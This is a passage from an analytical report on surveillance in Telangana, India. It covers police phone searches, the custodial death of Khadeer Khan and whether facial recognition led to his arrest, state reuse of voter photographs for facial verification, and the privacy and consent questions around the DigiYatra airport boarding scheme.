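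Police may have continued the searches after the notice. In 2023, Desai wrote in *In India's biggest surveillance state, 1 million cameras watch your every move* that police had searched commuters' WhatsApp messages for drug-related words a few months earlier, though this could be a loose reference to the 2021 searches.

### Khadeer Khan's arrest and death

In late January 2023 a young woman in Medak, a town 120 kilometres from Hyderabad, reported that a thief had thrown chilli powder in her eyes and taken her gold chain. Two cameras recorded a suspect with a handkerchief over his face. Plainclothes officers from Medak then went to Hyderabad and took Mohammed Khadeer Khan, a daily-wage labourer in his mid-thirties, from his sister's house. They later accepted that he was not the thief.

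The two sides disagree about how long the police held him. Indian law requires police to bring an arrested person before a magistrate within 24 hours.

| Account | Police took Khan | Police released him |
|---|---|---|
| Medak's police superintendent, February 2023 | 2 February | 3 February |
| Police version reported in May 2023 | 29 January | 30 January |
| Khan's wife, Siddeshwari | 29 January | 3 February |

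Both police versions limit the detention to about a day, but they contradict each other. According to South First's *Telangana custodial death* (2023), Siddeshwari told the National Commission for Minorities that she had a log of calls from the police station on 2 February and had brought her husband home the next day. A deputy superintendent also gave 3 February as the release date, so the dispute is over when the detention began. The family's account has problems too. South First's *On Khadeer's trail* (2023) reports that Siddeshwari's written complaint dates the raid on the sister's house to 2 February.

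Khan said in a video that officers had hung him upside down for two hours and beaten him all over his body, The News Minute reported. Doctors at three hospitals told South First that he had assault injuries and kidney failure. The doctor in Medak found bruises from sticks and a creatinine level of about 14, more than ten times the normal maximum (creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail). He attributed the kidney damage to muscle injuries. A doctor at the second hospital thought painkillers might also have contributed. Khan died on 16 February at Gandhi Hospital, whose superintendent blamed "severe assault".

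The deputy superintendent said the police had followed due procedure and that he was not sure how Khan died. According to *Medak custodial torture*, the state's lawyer argued in court that this was not a custodial death because Khan died 14 days after his interrogation. The delay does not rule out a beating as the cause. Because the police registered the death as suspicious rather than custodial, nobody had ordered a magistrate's inquiry when NewsMeter's *Medak lockup torture* was published.

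The police chief suspended four officers, and the Telangana High Court took up the case on its own initiative. In October 2025, *32 months on, Mohammed Khadeer's custodial torture case still pending* reported that six of the seven respondents had replied and that a lawyer expected a hearing within two to three months. A spokesman for a local political party said the officers had returned to duty within six months of their suspension. No court or official inquiry appears to have published a finding since. The torture therefore legally remains an allegation, though the medical evidence for it is strong.

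### Whether facial recognition was involved

In *Telangana*, an article for the news site Siasat, Kodali first suggested that the police had "possibly" found Khan through facial recognition. He inferred this from the superintendent's remark that Khan's facial features resembled those of the suspect on camera. He warned that the lack of information made it hard to draw firm conclusions, but elsewhere he wrote as if a system had definitely matched Khan's face.

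He corrected this in his column for The Wire, reporting that a fact-finding committee had concluded that facial recognition played no part and that the police had only unrecognisable footage of a masked man. The summary of the committee's report in *Medak cops violated laws* blames mistaken identification from camera footage and does not mention facial recognition, so the explicit conclusion that it played no part comes from Kodali's account.

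The committee's activists interviewed Khan's family, friends and neighbours, and there is no sign that they saw the police's search logs. But a finding that facial recognition caused Khan's arrest would have helped the High Court petition of one member, S.Q. Masood, which makes the committee's opposite conclusion more believable. The footage also supports that conclusion, because it would have given face-matching software little to work with. According to The News Minute's *Telangana custodial death victim was wrongly picked up through 'CCTV identification'*, Siddeshwari said the police told her that the thief had covered his face and that the hair on the back of his head looked like her husband's.

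Kodali's new explanation was that the police had gone after a convenient ex-convict and traced him through his phone. He admitted that he could not establish that Khan had a criminal history, but the Medak police had told The News Minute that Khan was involved in two property offences, in 2018 and 2019. If so, he was the kind of person the police keep on file, which supports Kodali's theory. But it also removes a reason to doubt that facial recognition was used, since Kodali had pointed out that the system could find Khan only if he was already in the database. Khan lived in Medak but was in Hyderabad when the police came for him, so he was not simply the nearest suspect.

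After the correction, the case no longer supports the argument that face matching is unreliable. On Kodali's revised account, officers acted on a vague resemblance and a police record, and phone data helped them reach Khan in another city, so more accurate software would not have saved him. According to Desai, Khan's call records placed him in Hyderabad at the time of the theft. The superintendent said the police released him after checking these records. If the police could establish his innocence from the records, they had no need to question him by force, and they could have checked them before taking him to Medak.

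Kodali ended the column by writing that Khan's death shows the new policing technology does not work. One case cannot show that, but it does contradict Satyanarayana, who told Desai that "no innocent has been implicated", unless he meant only the city of Hyderabad.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still attributes Khan's arrest to facial recognition, although that account was later corrected. It reproduces Kodali's original article as a source.

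### A manual, a moratorium or a ban

After Khan's death, Kodali asked for the footage from inside the police station, an investigation of the officers and publication of the Telangana police manual, which should set out the rules on arrest, custody and surveillance. The state has not published a manual since its formation in 2014. Kodali (2024) wrote in *Where the Police Act as Judge, Jury & Executioner* that the police did not release it even in response to an RTI request. In June 2024, he shared a letter to the chief minister from the National Alliance of People's Movements, a coalition of activist groups. The letter asked the state to publish the manual, put warrants online, set up oversight of every police request for personal data and open an inquiry into Khan's death, according to South First's *Activists write to Telangana CM Revant Reddy seeking 'comprehensive policing reforms'* (2024).

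In *Illegal use of Facial Recognition for Voter Verification in Telangana*, the Internet Freedom Foundation proposed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition, with public consultation during it. Desai reports that the foundation has also petitioned for a ban. Amnesty International campaigns for a ban on using the technology for mass surveillance.

A ban would stop street scans like Masood's, and a moratorium would suspend them. Neither would have prevented the WhatsApp searches or, if the committee is right, Khan's arrest. Kodali's proposals cover all of these, but officers may not obey published rules. According to the fact-finding committee, the Medak officers broke the Supreme Court's guidelines on arrest, which were already public, by coming in plain clothes without name tags.

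Oversight of each data request would probably be more effective than the manual, if officers cannot erase the evidence. In 2024 the Telangana police were investigating their own intelligence officers for spying on political leaders and destroying the records.

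## Voter photographs and airport boarding with DigiYatra

Outside policing, the Telangana government has used facial recognition since 2019 to check people who claim pensions and other public services. In some of these checks, it compared the person's live face with their voter ID photograph. Kodali objects that voters gave those photographs only for elections. He has a similar fear about what the government might later do with data from DigiYatra, which uses facial recognition to admit air passengers at Indian airports.

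### How the state obtained the voter roll

In 2015 the Election Commission of India began linking voter IDs to Aadhaar numbers to find people listed on the rolls more than once. In Telangana and neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, officials matched the records on the State Resident Data Hub, a state government database of residents' names, ages, photographs and addresses. The Reporters' Collective found that this gave the state government the voter roll. The Commission suspended the linking within two days of a Supreme Court order on 11 August 2015, but it did not expressly tell the state to destroy the data.

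In April 2018 Telangana's Chief Electoral Officer, the Commission's top official in the state, wrote that the office had "supplied/shared" the voter database with the hub. The News Minute's *'Telangana govt under BRS used electoral roll photos for facial recognition'* attributes what seems to be the same letter to the Andhra Pradesh officer. It also reports that by then officials had linked 18.3 million voters, about 71 percent of the total. That implies an electorate of about 26 million, which fits Telangana better than Andhra Pradesh, which has more people.

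The News Minute reports that the Hyderabad police used the same system to build their Integrated Information Hub. Kodali believes the state's various profile databases can all draw on the same data. If he is right, the police can access voter photographs, though his complaint about the photographs concerns civilian departments.

### Kodali's 2018 case against the Election Commission

Kodali first took the Election Commission to the Telangana High Court in 2018. He mainly challenged the software it used to find duplicate voters, which he said had led to the deletion of almost 2.7 million voters in Telangana and 1.9 million in Andhra Pradesh without a hearing. He asked for the source code, a log of the deletions and a forensic audit. He also wanted both state governments to delete the voter data they had received. The court refused to order this while the case was pending, according to Deccan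 Chronicle's *Telangana high court not to decide now on Election Commission data*.

The Commission replied that the software only flagged entries with similar details, and that registration officers followed the legal procedure to correct them. Kodali said in The Leaflet's *Disenfranchised by Aadhaar* that officers had deleted everyone the system flagged in 2015 without any verification.

In April 2022, Chief Justice Sharma found no documentary proof of the mass deletions and noted that four years had passed (*Srinivas Kodali vs The Election Commission Of India*, 2022). He told voters removed from the roll to apply again. He did not decide whether the Commission could lawfully share the roll with a state government. Kodali appealed, and in December 2022 the Supreme Court of India called on the other side to respond (*Srinivas Kodali versus The Election Commission of India & Ors*, 2022). The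 outcome is unclear.

### From pension checks to a polling trial

Telangana's IT department developed its facial recognition system, Real Time Digital Authentication of Identity (RTDAI), in 2019. It was first used for pensioners, who must prove each year that they are alive. Instead of visiting an office, a pensioner takes a selfie in the state's services app. The software checks that a live person is in front of the camera, then compares the name and other details with government records and the face with a stored photograph (1:1 verification).

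In 2020 the state tried RTDAI on voters at ten polling booths in municipal elections and added it to the online admissions portal for degree colleges, according to a government presentation from February 2023. Kodali found the presentation on the website of a state training institute. BOOM reported that the transport department also adopted RTDAI for driving licence renewals.

The polling trial took place in Kompally, near Hyderabad. A screenshot in The News Minute shows the app returning two voter records for one woman's face, as an example of a duplicate voter ID. Software has to compare a face with more than one record to find a duplicate, so RTDAI had probably gone beyond verification to a form of identification (1:N) by 2020.

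An official put the trial's success rate at 65 to 86 percent. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked the state for evidence of this in Project Panoptic's *RTIs to Telangana State Election Commission & Telangana State Technology Service*. If "success" means recognising a genuine voter, the software failed to recognise 14 to 35 of every 100 genuine voters.

Documents attached to Kodali's complaint contain similar failures. In the good examples, the software gave two pictures of the same person a similarity score above 90 percent and gave different people low scores, but in the bad ones it gave two pictures of the same person only 34 to 50 percent. BOOM does not say how many such cases there were, so the examples don't establish how often the software fails. These errors are false non-matches, which could prevent someone from receiving a pension payment or voting.

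### The August 2025 complaint

On 28 August 2025 Kodali sent a 75-page complaint to Telangana's Chief Electoral Officer, C. Sudarshan Reddy. He argued that the Representation of the People Act 1950 and its rules let election officials collect and keep voter rolls "solely for electoral purposes". He said officials therefore had no power to give voters' photographs to a state government, and the state had no power to use them for facial recognition. He added that the practice violated the Supreme Court's privacy ruling in *Puttaswamy*.

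The argument is strong for pensions, licences and college admissions, which have nothing to do with elections. It is weaker for the Kompally trial, because checking who is voting is an electoral purpose. The state would still need to point to a law that allows officials to use facial recognition for this.

Kodali made five demands, according to South First's *'Telangana misused EPIC photos for facial recognition system, deleting voters,' activist alleges* (2025). He asked Sudarshan Reddy to:

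- stop sharing voter data with the state or any other outside agency;
- audit the outside copies of the photographs and have them deleted;
- explain within 15 days what law had allowed the sharing;
- publish what data the office had shared and how many voters the deletions affected;
- commission an independent inquiry.

The most specific evidence came from S.Q. Masood's RTI request. It produced an invoice from Posidex Technologies, a Hyderabad company that worked on the pension system. Posidex billed the state for connecting the system to voter ID data and for using Amazon Web Services "to compare live photo with EPIC card photo". (EPIC is the voter ID card.)

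Two Posidex executives gave The Reporters' Collective different answers. Venkat Reddy, the chief executive, said that as far as he knew the application did not use the Commission's data, and that his company's component did not interact with any database. Both claims conflict with the invoice. G.T. Venkateshwar Rao, the managing director, said that the government chose the data and hosted the application, and that Posidex had no access to the data. Rao's account could be true, since a company can write software that runs on records its staff never see. But if the state used Amazon's cloud to compare the faces, voter photographs probably still passed through a private company's servers.

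### What the Chief Electoral Officer confirmed

Sudarshan Reddy asked the state government for an explanation and reported to the Election Commission on 23 September 2025. He wrote that the state had used voter data to compare personal details and photographs in its pension service between March 2019 and July 2021. The data covered 216,488 voters. He added that his office had not known about this use.

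The letter confirms Kodali's main complaint but gives a different route for the data. Kodali thought the photographs had probably come from the 2015 linking exercise, or possibly from the polling trial. Sudarshan Reddy wrote that the state got them through a software connection his office had provided to let government service centres print voter cards. Both the 2015 transfer and the later pension checks are documented, but nobody has shown that the checks used the 2015 copy. Deleting that copy, as Kodali had asked the High Court to order, might not have prevented the checks.

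The evidence for the other uses is thinner.

| Use of RTDAI | Date | Best evidence that it used voter photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pension checks | March 2019 to July 2021 | The Chief Electoral Officer's letter and the Posidex invoice |
| Polling trial in Kompally | January 2020 | The state's own presentation |
| College admissions | From 2020 | The state's own presentation |
| Driving licence renewals | Not stated | Kodali's complaint |

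No official appears to have named a law that allowed a connection approved for printing cards to supply a pension system for more than two years. The state could argue that pensioners agreed to the comparison, since a sample check in the presentation includes a voter ID number among the details the pensioner submitted. That would answer part of the privacy objection, but it would not explain how the connection came to be used for pensions.

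Sudarshan Reddy also asked the state whether private companies had received the data, but the state did not answer that question in its reply. The Election Commission has not responded publicly and does not appear to have acted on the letter. Kodali wrote on X that the officer seemed to agree there had been misuse but "seemed unbothered to act on it", according to Deccan Chronicle's *KCR Misused 2.16L Votes*. The headline is wrong because the state used voters' records, not their votes.

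### How DigiYatra works

DigiYatra opened to passengers in December 2022. A passenger installs the app, proves their identity through Aadhaar and takes a selfie. The app stores the result on the phone as an encrypted digital credential. Before a flight, the passenger shares the credential and flight details with the departure airport. Cameras at the terminal entrance, security and the boarding gate compare the passenger's face with the photograph, instead of staff checking documents.

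The Digi Yatra Foundation runs the scheme. It is a non-profit company set up in 2019 under the civil aviation ministry's policy. Its shareholders are airport operators, and public bodies hold 26 percent of the shares. Dataevolve, a Hyderabad start-up, built the system after winning a government competition.

Kodali objected to DigiYatra in February 2023, when only three airports had it, in The Wire's *How 'Digi Yatra' Can Potentially Be Used to Police Your Travel*. He expected the ministry to reward passengers who signed up, while others might wait longer at security. He also said the ministry planned to move from 1:1 to 1:N matching and to make money from passengers' data. He warned that the government could use such systems to stop dissenters from flying.

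### Whether passengers can refuse

Eleven days before the column appeared, the government told parliament in the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) that DigiYatra was voluntary. The legal case for the scheme depends on this. *Responsible AI for All* (2023), a study that NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, commissioned from the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, concluded that DigiYatra would have to meet the *Puttaswamy* conditions if it became mandatory in any way. The Internet Freedom Foundation thinks the scheme already fails those conditions because no statute governs it.

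Many early passengers did not make a real choice to use DigiYatra. The India Forum's *Digi Yatra* (2024), an article by the foundation's staff, describes reports of airport and security staff pressing or misleading people into enrolling. It cites a LocalCircles survey of 21,000 domestic passengers flying from Delhi, in which 29 percent had signed up without realising it and only 15 percent had used the service knowing its benefits. The foundation wants the scheme withdrawn, but the aviation minister and DigiYatra's chief executive, Suresh Khadakbhavi, also acknowledged the problem and promised staff training.

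Khadakbhavi later blamed the early practice of enrolling people for single journeys at airport kiosks. He told MIT Sloan Management Review, for its article *What India's DigiYatra Reveals About the Architecture of Frictionless Travel*, that passengers at the kiosks had to click through consent forms, and that few enrolments now happen there.

Kodali was therefore right that airports would push people to join, though he expected them to do it through longer queues. Nobody has published waiting times that would test that prediction. DigiYatra could shorten the ordinary queue by taking enrolled passengers out of it, or lengthen it if airports respond by cutting staff there.

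His claim that DigiYatra would soon force travellers to hand over their Aadhaar and biometric data has not come true. In a statement of 1 November 2026, the ministry counted more than 26.5 million users and 110 million journeys at 39 airports, according to IANS's *Digi Yatra trials for international passengers begin at 7 airports* (2026). The journey total was 77 million in early December 2025, so passengers made about 100,000 DigiYatra journeys a day in between. News On AIR's *Digi Yatra Enables Over 10 Crore Seamless Journeys Across Indian Airports* (2026) reported that India's domestic traffic passes 500,000 passengers on busy days, so roughly four in five passengers still fly without DigiYatra.

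DigiYatra's operators put adoption at 30 percent in late 2025 and want it to reach 80 percent by 2028, according to The Tribune's *Digi Yatra scales to 19 million users, targets 80% adoption by 2028*. If most passengers enrol, airports will have less reason to keep staffed lanes open, and refusing may become harder.

### Where the data goes

The ministry told parliament that passengers' data stays encrypted on their phones, that the departure airport receives it only for a limited time, and that the system deletes it within 24 hours of the flight. Khadakbhavi says there is no central database to hack.

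This design reduces the risk of a mass leak. But a camera at a gate needs a copy of the photograph to match a face, so the phone is not the only place that holds one. The India Forum also quotes a clause in the ministry's policy under which the airport keeps travel data, including the passenger's credential, for 30 days. The NITI Aayog study found a 24-hour limit for facial biometrics in the policy and recommended clear rules on deleting everything else. Airports could comply with both periods by deleting the facial data after a day and the other details after a month, but the ministry promised parliament that all the data would be deleted within 24 hours.

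In March 2024, during a contract dispute, the Delhi High Court temporarily barred Dataevolve, the company that built DigiYatra, from using or transferring passenger data and told it to hand over its access to the system. Courts issue such orders as a precaution, so this one does not prove that the company held passengers' identities, but it suggests that the company's access was wide enough to worry the DigiYatra Foundation.

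Kodali called the 24-hour promise "a limited point" because he was more worried about records of who travels where. Deleting a passenger's face data does not remove their travel history, and a link to Aadhaar would make that history easier to join to other records. The ministry denies any tracking or profiling. Even without DigiYatra, the government could learn who flew from the passenger lists that airlines already hold.

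DigiYatra's policy supports Kodali's claim about commercial use. The NITI Aayog study found that passengers may agree to share data with taxi operators and other businesses, and recommended that sharing be off by default. The India Forum reports that the privacy policy also allows sharing for marketing and promotions. Neither source shows that a company has received passengers' data this way.

### Identification and no-fly lists

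Kodali cited the ministry's long-term plans for the move to 1:N matching but did not name a document. The trials for international passengers that began in November 2026 use 1:1 matching at enrolment, when the app compares a selfie with the photograph in the passport's chip. It is less clear how matching works at the gate. If a passenger also scans a boarding pass, the software can look up one record and check the face against it. If the passenger shows only a face, the software has to search everyone who has shared a credential with the airport, which is already identification, though on a much smaller database than the police use.

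Kodali accepts no-fly lists for unruly passengers but says they lack due process. His warning about dissenters is about what the government could do, and neither his column nor the later criticism in The India Forum names anyone stopped through DigiYatra. An airline can enforce a no-fly list without facial recognition by checking the name on a ticket against an identity card. Face matching would help most in catching someone travelling under a false name, and it would become far more powerful if airports searched every traveller's face against a list of wanted people.

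DigiYatra may also spread beyond airports, as RTDAI spread beyond pensions. In mid-2026 its operators were exploring uses outside aviation, according to Travel Turtle's *Digi Yatra crosses 100 Million usages*. Such an expansion would not necessarily repeat what happened to voter photographs, because passengers could decide whether to share the credential again, whereas the state drew voters' photographs from a government database without giving them a choice.

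Misuse of DigiYatra would be harder to discover, however. Masood obtained the Posidex invoice through an RTI request, but the Digi Yatra Foundation is outside the RTI Act, and the government's cybersecurity agency, which helps audit the system, is exempt from it. The lack of a documented case is therefore less reassuring than it would be for a public department. The NITI Aayog study recommended regular audits by independent, accredited auditors. Publishing the results would let outsiders check whether airports delete the data they promise to delete.
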